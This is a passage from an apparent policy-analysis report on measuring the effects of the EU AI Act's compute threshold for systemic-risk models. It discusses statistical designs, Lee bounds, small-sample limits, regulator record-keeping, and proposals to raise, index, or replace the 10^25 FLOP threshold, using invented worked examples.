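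Another approach, in *Noise-Induced Randomization in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2020), treats random error in the measure as randomly assigning cases near the cutoff to one side or the other. According to the paper, this does not suit every measure. It probably does not suit compute, because the Commission lets providers choose their estimation method, and a provider near the threshold can choose the one that gives the lower figure.

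The Commission can also designate models below the 10^25 threshold and accept a provider's case that a model above it poses no systemic risk, so the threshold does not fully determine which models are covered. Economists call this a fuzzy design and estimate the effect of coverage by dividing the jump in the outcome by the jump in coverage. If testing rises by 12 points at the threshold while coverage rises from 10% to 90%, the estimated effect is 12 ÷ 0.8 = 15 points.

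This correction works only if the threshold has no effect on testing except by determining which models the law covers. But the guidelines allow providers below the threshold to sign up to the code of practice's commitments on systemic risk, and some may do so because they expect the Commission to designate their models. The law would then have improved behaviour on both sides of the threshold, and the study would not measure the improvement below it.

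### Bounds when the law affects who enters

None of these designs works well when the law itself changes which models are above the threshold. Lee (2009) faced a similar problem in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, which studies Job Corps, a large American training programme for disadvantaged young people. A randomised experiment barred some applicants from the programme for three years. But researchers can observe wages only for people with jobs, and the programme changed who had a job, so the employed people in the two groups were not necessarily alike.

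Lee's solution is to find the range of effects that the data allow. If the programme raised employment, some employed participants have jobs only because of it. Their share of all employed participants is

p = (e₁ − e₀) ÷ e₁

where e₁ is the employment rate with the programme and e₀ the rate without it. Nobody knows which participants they are, so Lee first removes the lowest-paid share p, which gives the highest possible effect, and then the highest-paid share p, which gives the lowest. The result applies to people who would have had jobs either way. By the end of the four-year follow-up, the method ruled out effects on wages below −3.7% and above 11.2%. An older method, which fills in every missing wage with the highest or lowest plausible value, gave a range of −75% to 80%.

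When developers avoid a compute threshold, the law removes models from the covered set, so the researcher trims the group without the law instead. In the avoidance example, 80 models would have been above the line without the law, and 48 of them would have been tested. With the law, only 60 were above the line, and 80% of those were tested. The researcher therefore removes 20 models from the 80. If she removes untested ones, 48 of the remaining 60 are tested, or 80%, and the estimated effect of the law is zero. If she removes tested ones, 28 of the remaining 60 are tested, or 47%, and the estimated effect is an increase of 33 percentage points. Lee proves that these bounds are the tightest that the data and assumptions allow.

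They depend on how many models would have been above the threshold without the law. The table still uses the 60 covered models and is based on the assumption that 60% of models would have been tested without the law.

| Models above the line without the law | Share to trim | Range for the law's effect |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 14% | +10 to +27 points |
| 80 | 25% | 0 to +33 points |
| 100 | 40% | −20 to +47 points |

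Lee took the equivalent number from the randomised control group. For AI models, the best available source is a forecast that does not account for regulation, such as Kumar and Manning's, whose high estimate for 2028 is about three times the low one. With that much uncertainty, a researcher often could not tell whether the law had helped or harmed.

The method also assumes that the law either only adds models to the regulated set or only removes them. Designation breaks this assumption, since it adds models while avoidance removes them. A researcher who knows which models were designated could restore the assumption by analysing them separately. Even then, the bounds leave out the models that developers kept below the threshold, and legislators may care most about the law's effect on those.

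### How little 15 models can show

Suppose the researcher picks the best of these designs and has 15 models in each period, about as many as the forecast expects near the frontier each year. If 60% had external tests in both periods, the 95% confidence interval on the difference is

± 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 15 + 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 15) ≈ ± 0.35

or 35 points either way. Even if tested models rose from 9 of 15 to 13 of 15, an increase of 27 points, the interval would run from about −4 to +57 and still include zero.

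| Models in each period | 95% interval around the difference |
|---|---|
| 6 | ±55 points |
| 15 | ±35 points |
| 35 | ±23 points |
| 185 | ±10 points |

The forecast's 90% range for new models near the frontier in one year is 6 to 35. To measure a difference to within 10 points, a researcher would need 185 models in each period, which would take about 12 years to accumulate at 15 models a year. A regression discontinuity study with six models on each side of the line would be as imprecise as the estimate in the first row.

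The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the formula counts every model as an independent observation. If the 15 models came from five developers that each treated all their models alike, she would in effect have only five independent observations per period, and the interval would be about ±61 points.

A researcher who has data on every model in the group still needs an interval if she wants to know whether the law changed developers' habits, because chance affects the counts. For example, a delayed contract with a testing company could change whether one model counts as tested. If she only wants to report that testing rose from 9 models to 13, she needs no interval, since she is not drawing a sample.

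Rare events are harder still. If 15 models have had no serious incident, the highest rate that the data do not rule out at the 95% level solves

(1 − r)^15 = 0.05

which gives r ≈ 18%. A common shortcut, three divided by the number of models, gives 20%. So a record with no incidents is compatible with a true rate of nearly one model in five. To rule out a rate above 1%, she would need about 300 models without an incident.

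Graded outcomes can give more information about the same models than yes-or-no outcomes, which count two days of testing by one outside expert the same as three months by a large team. Recording the days of testing, the number of testers, or the share of recommended evaluations completed would show improvements among models that already had some testing. According to the guidelines, outside evaluators may use inconsistent methods at first, so the records should also describe the methods.

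### The records a regulator would have to keep

Most of these designs need information that no public source holds. The European Commission's *Article 52* does not require the Commission to preserve earlier versions of its public list of models with systemic risk. For evaluation, a regulator would need to keep:

- each model's training compute, both as the provider estimated it before training and as it turned out, with the method and margin of error, and updated after further training;
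- the date of its release in the jurisdiction, the dates of later versions and the date of its retirement;
- its developer and the pre-training run it came from, so that researchers can group related models;
- the dates on which its legal status began and ended, and whether the reason was the threshold, a designation or a successful challenge;
- its status under every past threshold, so that after an amendment researchers can calculate the same year's results under both the old rule and the new one;
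- the tests, safeguards and incidents, with dates and a measure of how many people used the model.

Changes in a model's legal status need to be dated carefully because the AI Act's rules on when duties start and end vary by case. A designated model's duties begin when the provider learns of the decision. If a provider failed to notify the Commission of a model above the threshold, the duties date back to when the model met the condition. After a successful challenge, the duties end only when the provider learns that it succeeded. A database that recorded only a model's current status would put some of these models in the wrong group for part of the time.

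The regulator would need the same records for models somewhat below the threshold, perhaps from 10^24 FLOP, because reweighting with a comparison group and regression discontinuity both depend on them. Under the guidelines, providers below 10^25 FLOP should monitor their compute closely but need not report it. The Commission can request information from them, and they must keep technical documentation on training and testing for its AI Office, which enforces these rules. But open-source releases below the threshold are exempt from the documentation duty, so the comparison group would lack routine records for many of the models that outsiders can study most easily.

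## Proposals to move or replace the thresholds

Researchers can correct for changes in the set of regulated models, but legislators could also change the rule that defines it. They could keep the compute threshold, raise it, or tie it to the largest training run. They could also stop relying on compute and select models by test results, number of users or developer size. A new rule would shift the averages for regulated models on the day it takes effect, even if no developer does anything differently.

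The invented example shows how large the shift can be. In year 3, there were 80 models above 10^25 FLOP. Leading developers had 20 of them, 90% with external tests, and other developers had 60, 50% with external tests. Suppose that ten of the leaders' models and 14 of the other developers' models are also above 10^26 FLOP, and that all ten of those leaders' models and four of the 14 are within a factor of ten of the largest run. Each group's testing rate is the same at every size above 10^25. Leading developers also have ten models below 10^25, six of them tested. As in the earlier incident example, the leaders' 20 models above 10^25 are the most widely used and cause an average of 0.4 serious incidents each, while all other models cause none.

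| Rule | Models covered | With external tests | Testing rate | Incidents per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 80 | 48 | 60% | 0.10 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 24 | 16 | 67% | 0.17 |
| At least a tenth of the largest run | 14 | 11 | 79% | 0.29 |
| The most widely used models | 20 | 18 | 90% | 0.40 |
| All models from leading developers | 30 | 24 | 80% | 0.27 |

If a regulator raised the threshold to 10^26, it could report that testing had improved by seven points, while a critic could report that incidents per model had risen by two-thirds. Both could be correct even though the same companies were making the same models in the same way.

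### Keeping the number where it is

The practical argument for a fixed threshold is that companies can plan around it. According to the JRC's *Training Compute Thresholds*, developers plan a model's infrastructure 3 to 12 months before training starts, and a full training run typically takes another 2 to 6 months. If the threshold could move during that time, a company would not know which duties to budget for.

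There is also a safety argument against a threshold that moves with the frontier. A model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon is still dangerous after a better model comes out, so a regulator has no obvious reason to stop regulating it then. Kumar and Manning, who forecast the model counts in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, accept that the choice between a fixed and a moving threshold depends partly on whether a model's risk comes from its absolute compute or from its position relative to the frontier.

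But as training methods improve, the same amount of compute can produce a more dangerous model. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a threshold that tracked the capability of a 10^25 FLOP model from 2023 would fall to about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP by 2026. The safety argument therefore supports lowering the threshold over time, which hardly anyone wants. The JRC study's four outside authors call lowering it a last resort, because a lower threshold could bring in many old models unless the law added a further condition, such as a development date. They would rather use other rules for capabilities that have spread to smaller models.

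Heim and Koessler, in the other paper titled *Training Compute Thresholds*, add that the threshold should fall no faster than efficiency improves. If AI helps defenders as much as attackers, or if institutions get better at handling attacks and failures, the same capability becomes less dangerous over time. The threshold might then stay where it is or rise.

The wording of the EU AI Act is also an argument against a permanently fixed threshold. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler argue that if legislators had meant the most advanced models as of a particular date, they would have named the date for legal certainty. On this reading, the Commission has to adjust the threshold as the most advanced models change. Heim and Koessler are more critical of the Act's instruction to consider "increased hardware efficiency". Cheaper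 computing lets more companies train models with 10^25 FLOP, but it doesn't make those models more or less dangerous. It is a reason to raise the threshold only if the aim is to reduce the burden on smaller companies and the regulator's staff.

A fixed compute threshold is convenient for researchers because the legal definition is the same in every year of their data. The mix of models still changes, but gradually, and researchers can correct for that with Kitagawa's formula.

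### Raising the threshold to 10^26

The JRC study, which Heim co-wrote, recommends raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. It argues that a threshold of 10^25 covers too many models, including older ones that probably do not pose systemic risks, and that regulators should concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced.

The paper gives reasons to move the threshold in both directions. Better training methods are a reason to lower it, while limited regulatory staff and society's adaptation to AI are reasons to raise it. The recommendation is based on the view that the threshold should show regulators what the newest models can do, and that tracking a particular level of capability is too hard as methods improve. A regulator that wanted to cover every model above some level of danger could accept the same evidence and reject the recommendation.

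A threshold of 10^26 would not match the target of 10 to 20 models for long. Kumar and Manning put the number of publicly available models above it at two in April 2025, and their median forecast is 24 by the end of 2026 and 47 a year later. The JRC researchers expect to keep adjusting the threshold, and they calculate that one meant to last six months should allow for a doubling of training compute. If the Commission doubled it every six months, it would rise from 10^26 to 6.4 × 10^27 in three years, and a study covering that period would have to deal with seven definitions of a regulated model.

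Scheduled reviews also let companies time their releases around changes. A company that expects the threshold to double in January can put off a release until February. To limit surprises, the JRC authors suggest that regulators publish a non-binding range for future thresholds and perhaps set a minimum time between changes, with an emergency procedure for breakthroughs. In their detailed chapter, they tentatively prefer a permanent body that would assess the threshold continuously. It could react faster than a panel that meets twice a year, but would give companies less certainty.

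The main objection to 10^26 is that some of the strongest models may fall below it. JRC researchers warned that compute thresholds would stop working if developers kept improving old base models with cheap post-training, but they saw no sign of this. GPT-5 later came closer to that pattern, as it very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5. One release does not prove the warning right, since OpenAI may return to larger runs. But with a threshold of 10^26, the Commission would have to rely more on designating models individually, and it would need to find them first.

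The higher threshold would also reduce the data available for evaluating the Act. In the example, 56 models leave the covered set, and their providers no longer have to report serious incidents or evaluate the models for systemic risk. A researcher who wanted to continue the old data series for models above 10^25 would have to collect the missing data herself.

If external testing of new models between 10^25 and 10^26 fell after the duties ended, while testing above 10^26 held steady, that would be good evidence that the law had been keeping the testing rate up. If testing in the lower range did not fall, the result would be harder to interpret, because companies might have kept up a habit that the law had started.

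Raising the EU threshold would also align it with those of California, New York, Illinois and South Korea, which companies would presumably welcome. But models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP are currently above only the EU's threshold, so researchers can study a group to which only the European duties apply. With a common threshold, almost every model the EU covers would also be above California's, and it would be much harder to tell which law had changed a developer's behaviour.

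### Tying the threshold to the largest training run

If the law specified a formula, no one would have to raise the threshold by hand. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* examines frontier-connected thresholds, which could cover, for example, models trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run. Their main advantage is a predictable workload for regulators, with a median forecast of 14 to 16 newly covered models a year.

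That forecast counts new models, however, and the total depends on what happens to the old ones. If a model stays covered once it has qualified, the medians add up to about 60 models from 2025 to 2028. This is well below the 142 that would newly cross 10^25, but it is still a growing set. The total levels off only if models leave when newer ones overtake them, and they would leave quickly. If the largest run grows by a factor of g each year, a model that started at a fraction m of the largest run falls below a tenth of it after

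t = log(10 × m) ÷ log g

years. With fourfold growth, even the largest model of its day (m = 1) would leave after about 20 months, and a typical model in the group, at about a third of the largest run, after ten. A researcher who compared the covered sets of two dates two years apart would find no model in both. A model could also lose its duties while millions of people were still using it, and its later incidents would no longer count.

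Companies could influence the formula through what they disclose, as the JRC paper points out. Grok 4, trained with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would put the threshold at 5 × 10^25. If a company announced a run of 2 × 10^27, the threshold would rise to 2 × 10^26, and some of its competitors' next models would fall outside rules that would have covered them had the company kept quiet. The Commission could instead use the confidential figures in providers' notifications, but then anyone could multiply the published threshold by ten to work out the size of the undisclosed run.

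The JRC study also describes a variant that follows the growth trend of frontier models as a group, which no single company could easily move. However, the threshold could rise faster than the models' training compute. If 10^25 had grown fourfold a year from December 2023, when EU negotiators agreed on the Act, it would reach 6.4 × 10^26 in December 2026, above the largest publicly known training run. The law would then cover no publicly known model until developers caught up with the trend. Heim and Koessler therefore want regulators to keep the power to correct even an automatic threshold.

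None of these formulas deals with efficient small models. A model that matches last year's best with a hundredth of the compute of this year's largest run is outside the rule, and there will be more such models if the largest runs grow faster.

### Selecting models by capability or by number of users

Compute was an attractive measure while developers improved models mainly through larger training runs. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), regulators could track scarce chips and energy to see which companies were training larger models, and could roughly predict what a larger run would produce. The case for measuring capability directly gets stronger as developers get more of their improvements from other sources. The AI Act already defines its legal category by capabilities.

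However, capability tests are unreliable as a legal trigger. Heim and Koessler point out that small changes in a question's wording can greatly change a model's answers, and that it is hard to prove a model lacks an ability, because testers may not have found the right way to draw it out. Researchers also disagree about which tests are adequate, and comprehensive testing takes a lot of work.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that a law applying only to models with dangerous properties would give companies a reason not to look for those properties or publish what they found. Governments and the public currently learn much of what they know about the risks from the companies' own research, so a badly designed trigger could leave them knowing less than they would without a law.

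Reach, the number of users a model has, is easier to count. The AI Act lists it among the criteria for designating a model, and it presumes high market impact if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. The strongest argument for using reach is that a fault in a widely used model harms more people. But nobody knows before a model's release how many users it will have, so reach cannot trigger duties that apply during training. A threshold based on reach would also miss a dangerous model with few users, such as one stolen by a criminal group or used only inside a company.

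Heim and Koessler would use capability tests alongside compute to make sure that the rules cover the most capable models, and user numbers to cover the most widely used. The European Commission says it can already do something similar by designating models below the EU's threshold based on capability evaluations, number of users, scalability or access to tools.

Either measure would complicate comparisons over time. When a regulator replaces an outdated test with a harder one, a different set of models will qualify. A reach trigger distorts comparisons more directly, because models with more users have more opportunities to cause incidents. The rule therefore selects models partly by the outcome the researcher wants to study. In the example, incidents per covered model rise from 0.10 to 0.40. A model could also enter the covered set a year after its release, when it becomes popular, and would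 count as untested if its developer had followed the rules for uncovered models until then.

### Regulating large developers

A paper by Dean Ball, who later joined the White House science office, and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposes that the law apply to companies instead of models. Their sample wording would cover a company that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of advanced general AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration, and suggest that a law could count only spending on compute or combine several tests.

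Part of the case for moving or replacing the thresholds is that training compute is getting harder to define. If a model keeps learning while customers use it, a regulator has to decide whether all that use counts as training. If a covered model discovers a more efficient design and the developer uses it to train a smaller model, the regulator has to decide whether the smaller model should be covered too. The European Commission's guidelines have settled some of these questions for the EU, including how to count synthetic data. But American states could answer them differently, so the same model could be regulated in one state and not in another.

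Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that many risks are not tied to any one model. A company might fail to protect a valuable training method from foreign spies, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might run hundreds of small models together, each below the threshold, on a task that none of them could do alone. A law that covers the company can deal with all of these. They compare AI companies with banks, whose products change constantly and can become risky overnight because of a failure elsewhere in the firm, and contrast them with drug makers, since a pill that has left the factory does not usually become more dangerous when the manufacturer later makes a mistake.

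Proponents of a spending threshold expect legislators to revise it much less often than a compute threshold, because the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the list of leading models. This is plausible, but the proposed $1 billion threshold would still be fixed while the industry grows. Spending on chips for the largest training runs has roughly tripled every year. If a company that spends $150 million a year on AI research increased its spending at that rate, it would cross the threshold in two years.

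A spending test would also exempt some capable models from smaller companies. Training a model with slightly more than 10^25 FLOP costs tens of millions of dollars, so a company with a research budget of $900 million could train several and stay outside the law. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this an advantage because it protects start-ups and lets the government's few technical experts focus on the largest firms. A regulator most worried about a cheap model with a dangerous ability would see it as a gap. Companies would also have to decide which salaries and chips count as general AI research, and the French and American firms in the earlier studies used that kind of discretion to their advantage.

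The laws in California, New York and Illinois combine the two approaches by applying a revenue test only to developers with a model trained using more than 10^26 operations. A company with large revenue but no such model has no duties under these laws. A start-up that has raised billions from investors but has almost no sales has only the lighter duties, even if it trains the most powerful model in the world. New York's original test, based on spending on compute, was closer to what Ball and Ramakrishnan propose.

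A researcher could compare the same companies before and after a change, but there would be very few of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American firms at the frontier. With eight companies, a policy change at one would move the average by 12.5 points.

Switching from a model-based to a company-based law would also produce the most complicated break. In the example, 60 models from other developers would leave the covered set and ten small ones from leading developers would enter it. The testing rate would rise from 60% to 80%, even though only 60% of the newly covered models are tested, the same as the old average. A researcher could avoid the jump by calculating both years' results for leading developers only, if she had data on their smaller models from before the change.

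### Where the European Commission's review stands

The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that the Commission "must adjust this threshold when necessary" to account for technological developments. In another set of answers, the Commission explains that its AI Office monitors the technology continuously and that a delegated act could change the number or add further thresholds. Additional thresholds would allow a compromise, with light duties from 10^25 and heavier ones from 10^26, although the Commission has not proposed this.

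In February 2026 the review appeared to be moving forward. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported on an internal note, seen by the news service MLex, that listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. The procedures for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models were at the top of the list. The Commission gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk, though it was unclear whether that ruled out adopting them in 2026. If the Commission kept to this order, it would decide whether to change the compute threshold before it worked out the alternatives to compute.

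Two months later the Commission had still not committed to a change. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that experts and EU governments had urged it to update the threshold, and that tens of models were expected to exceed the threshold in the following months. He described the decision as an early test of whether the Act can keep up with the market and how far doing so is compatible with predictable law.

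The Digital Omnibus postponed many duties for high-risk AI systems, but according to the National Law Review, the duties for general-purpose models, including those on systemic risk, stayed on their original timetable. The Commission's power to fine providers took effect in August 2026 with the threshold still at 10^25 FLOP.

In October 2026 the Commission was reviewing answers from more than 30 companies to its requests for information. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, defended the Act's ability to keep pace with developments. She pointed to rules that cover a model's whole lifecycle and to the recommendations of a scientific panel of 60 experts. The panel can also alert the Commission to risky models below the threshold, so the Commission could respond to some of the criticism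 by designating more models without changing the threshold. Each designation would still change the set of covered models, so a researcher would need to know its date.
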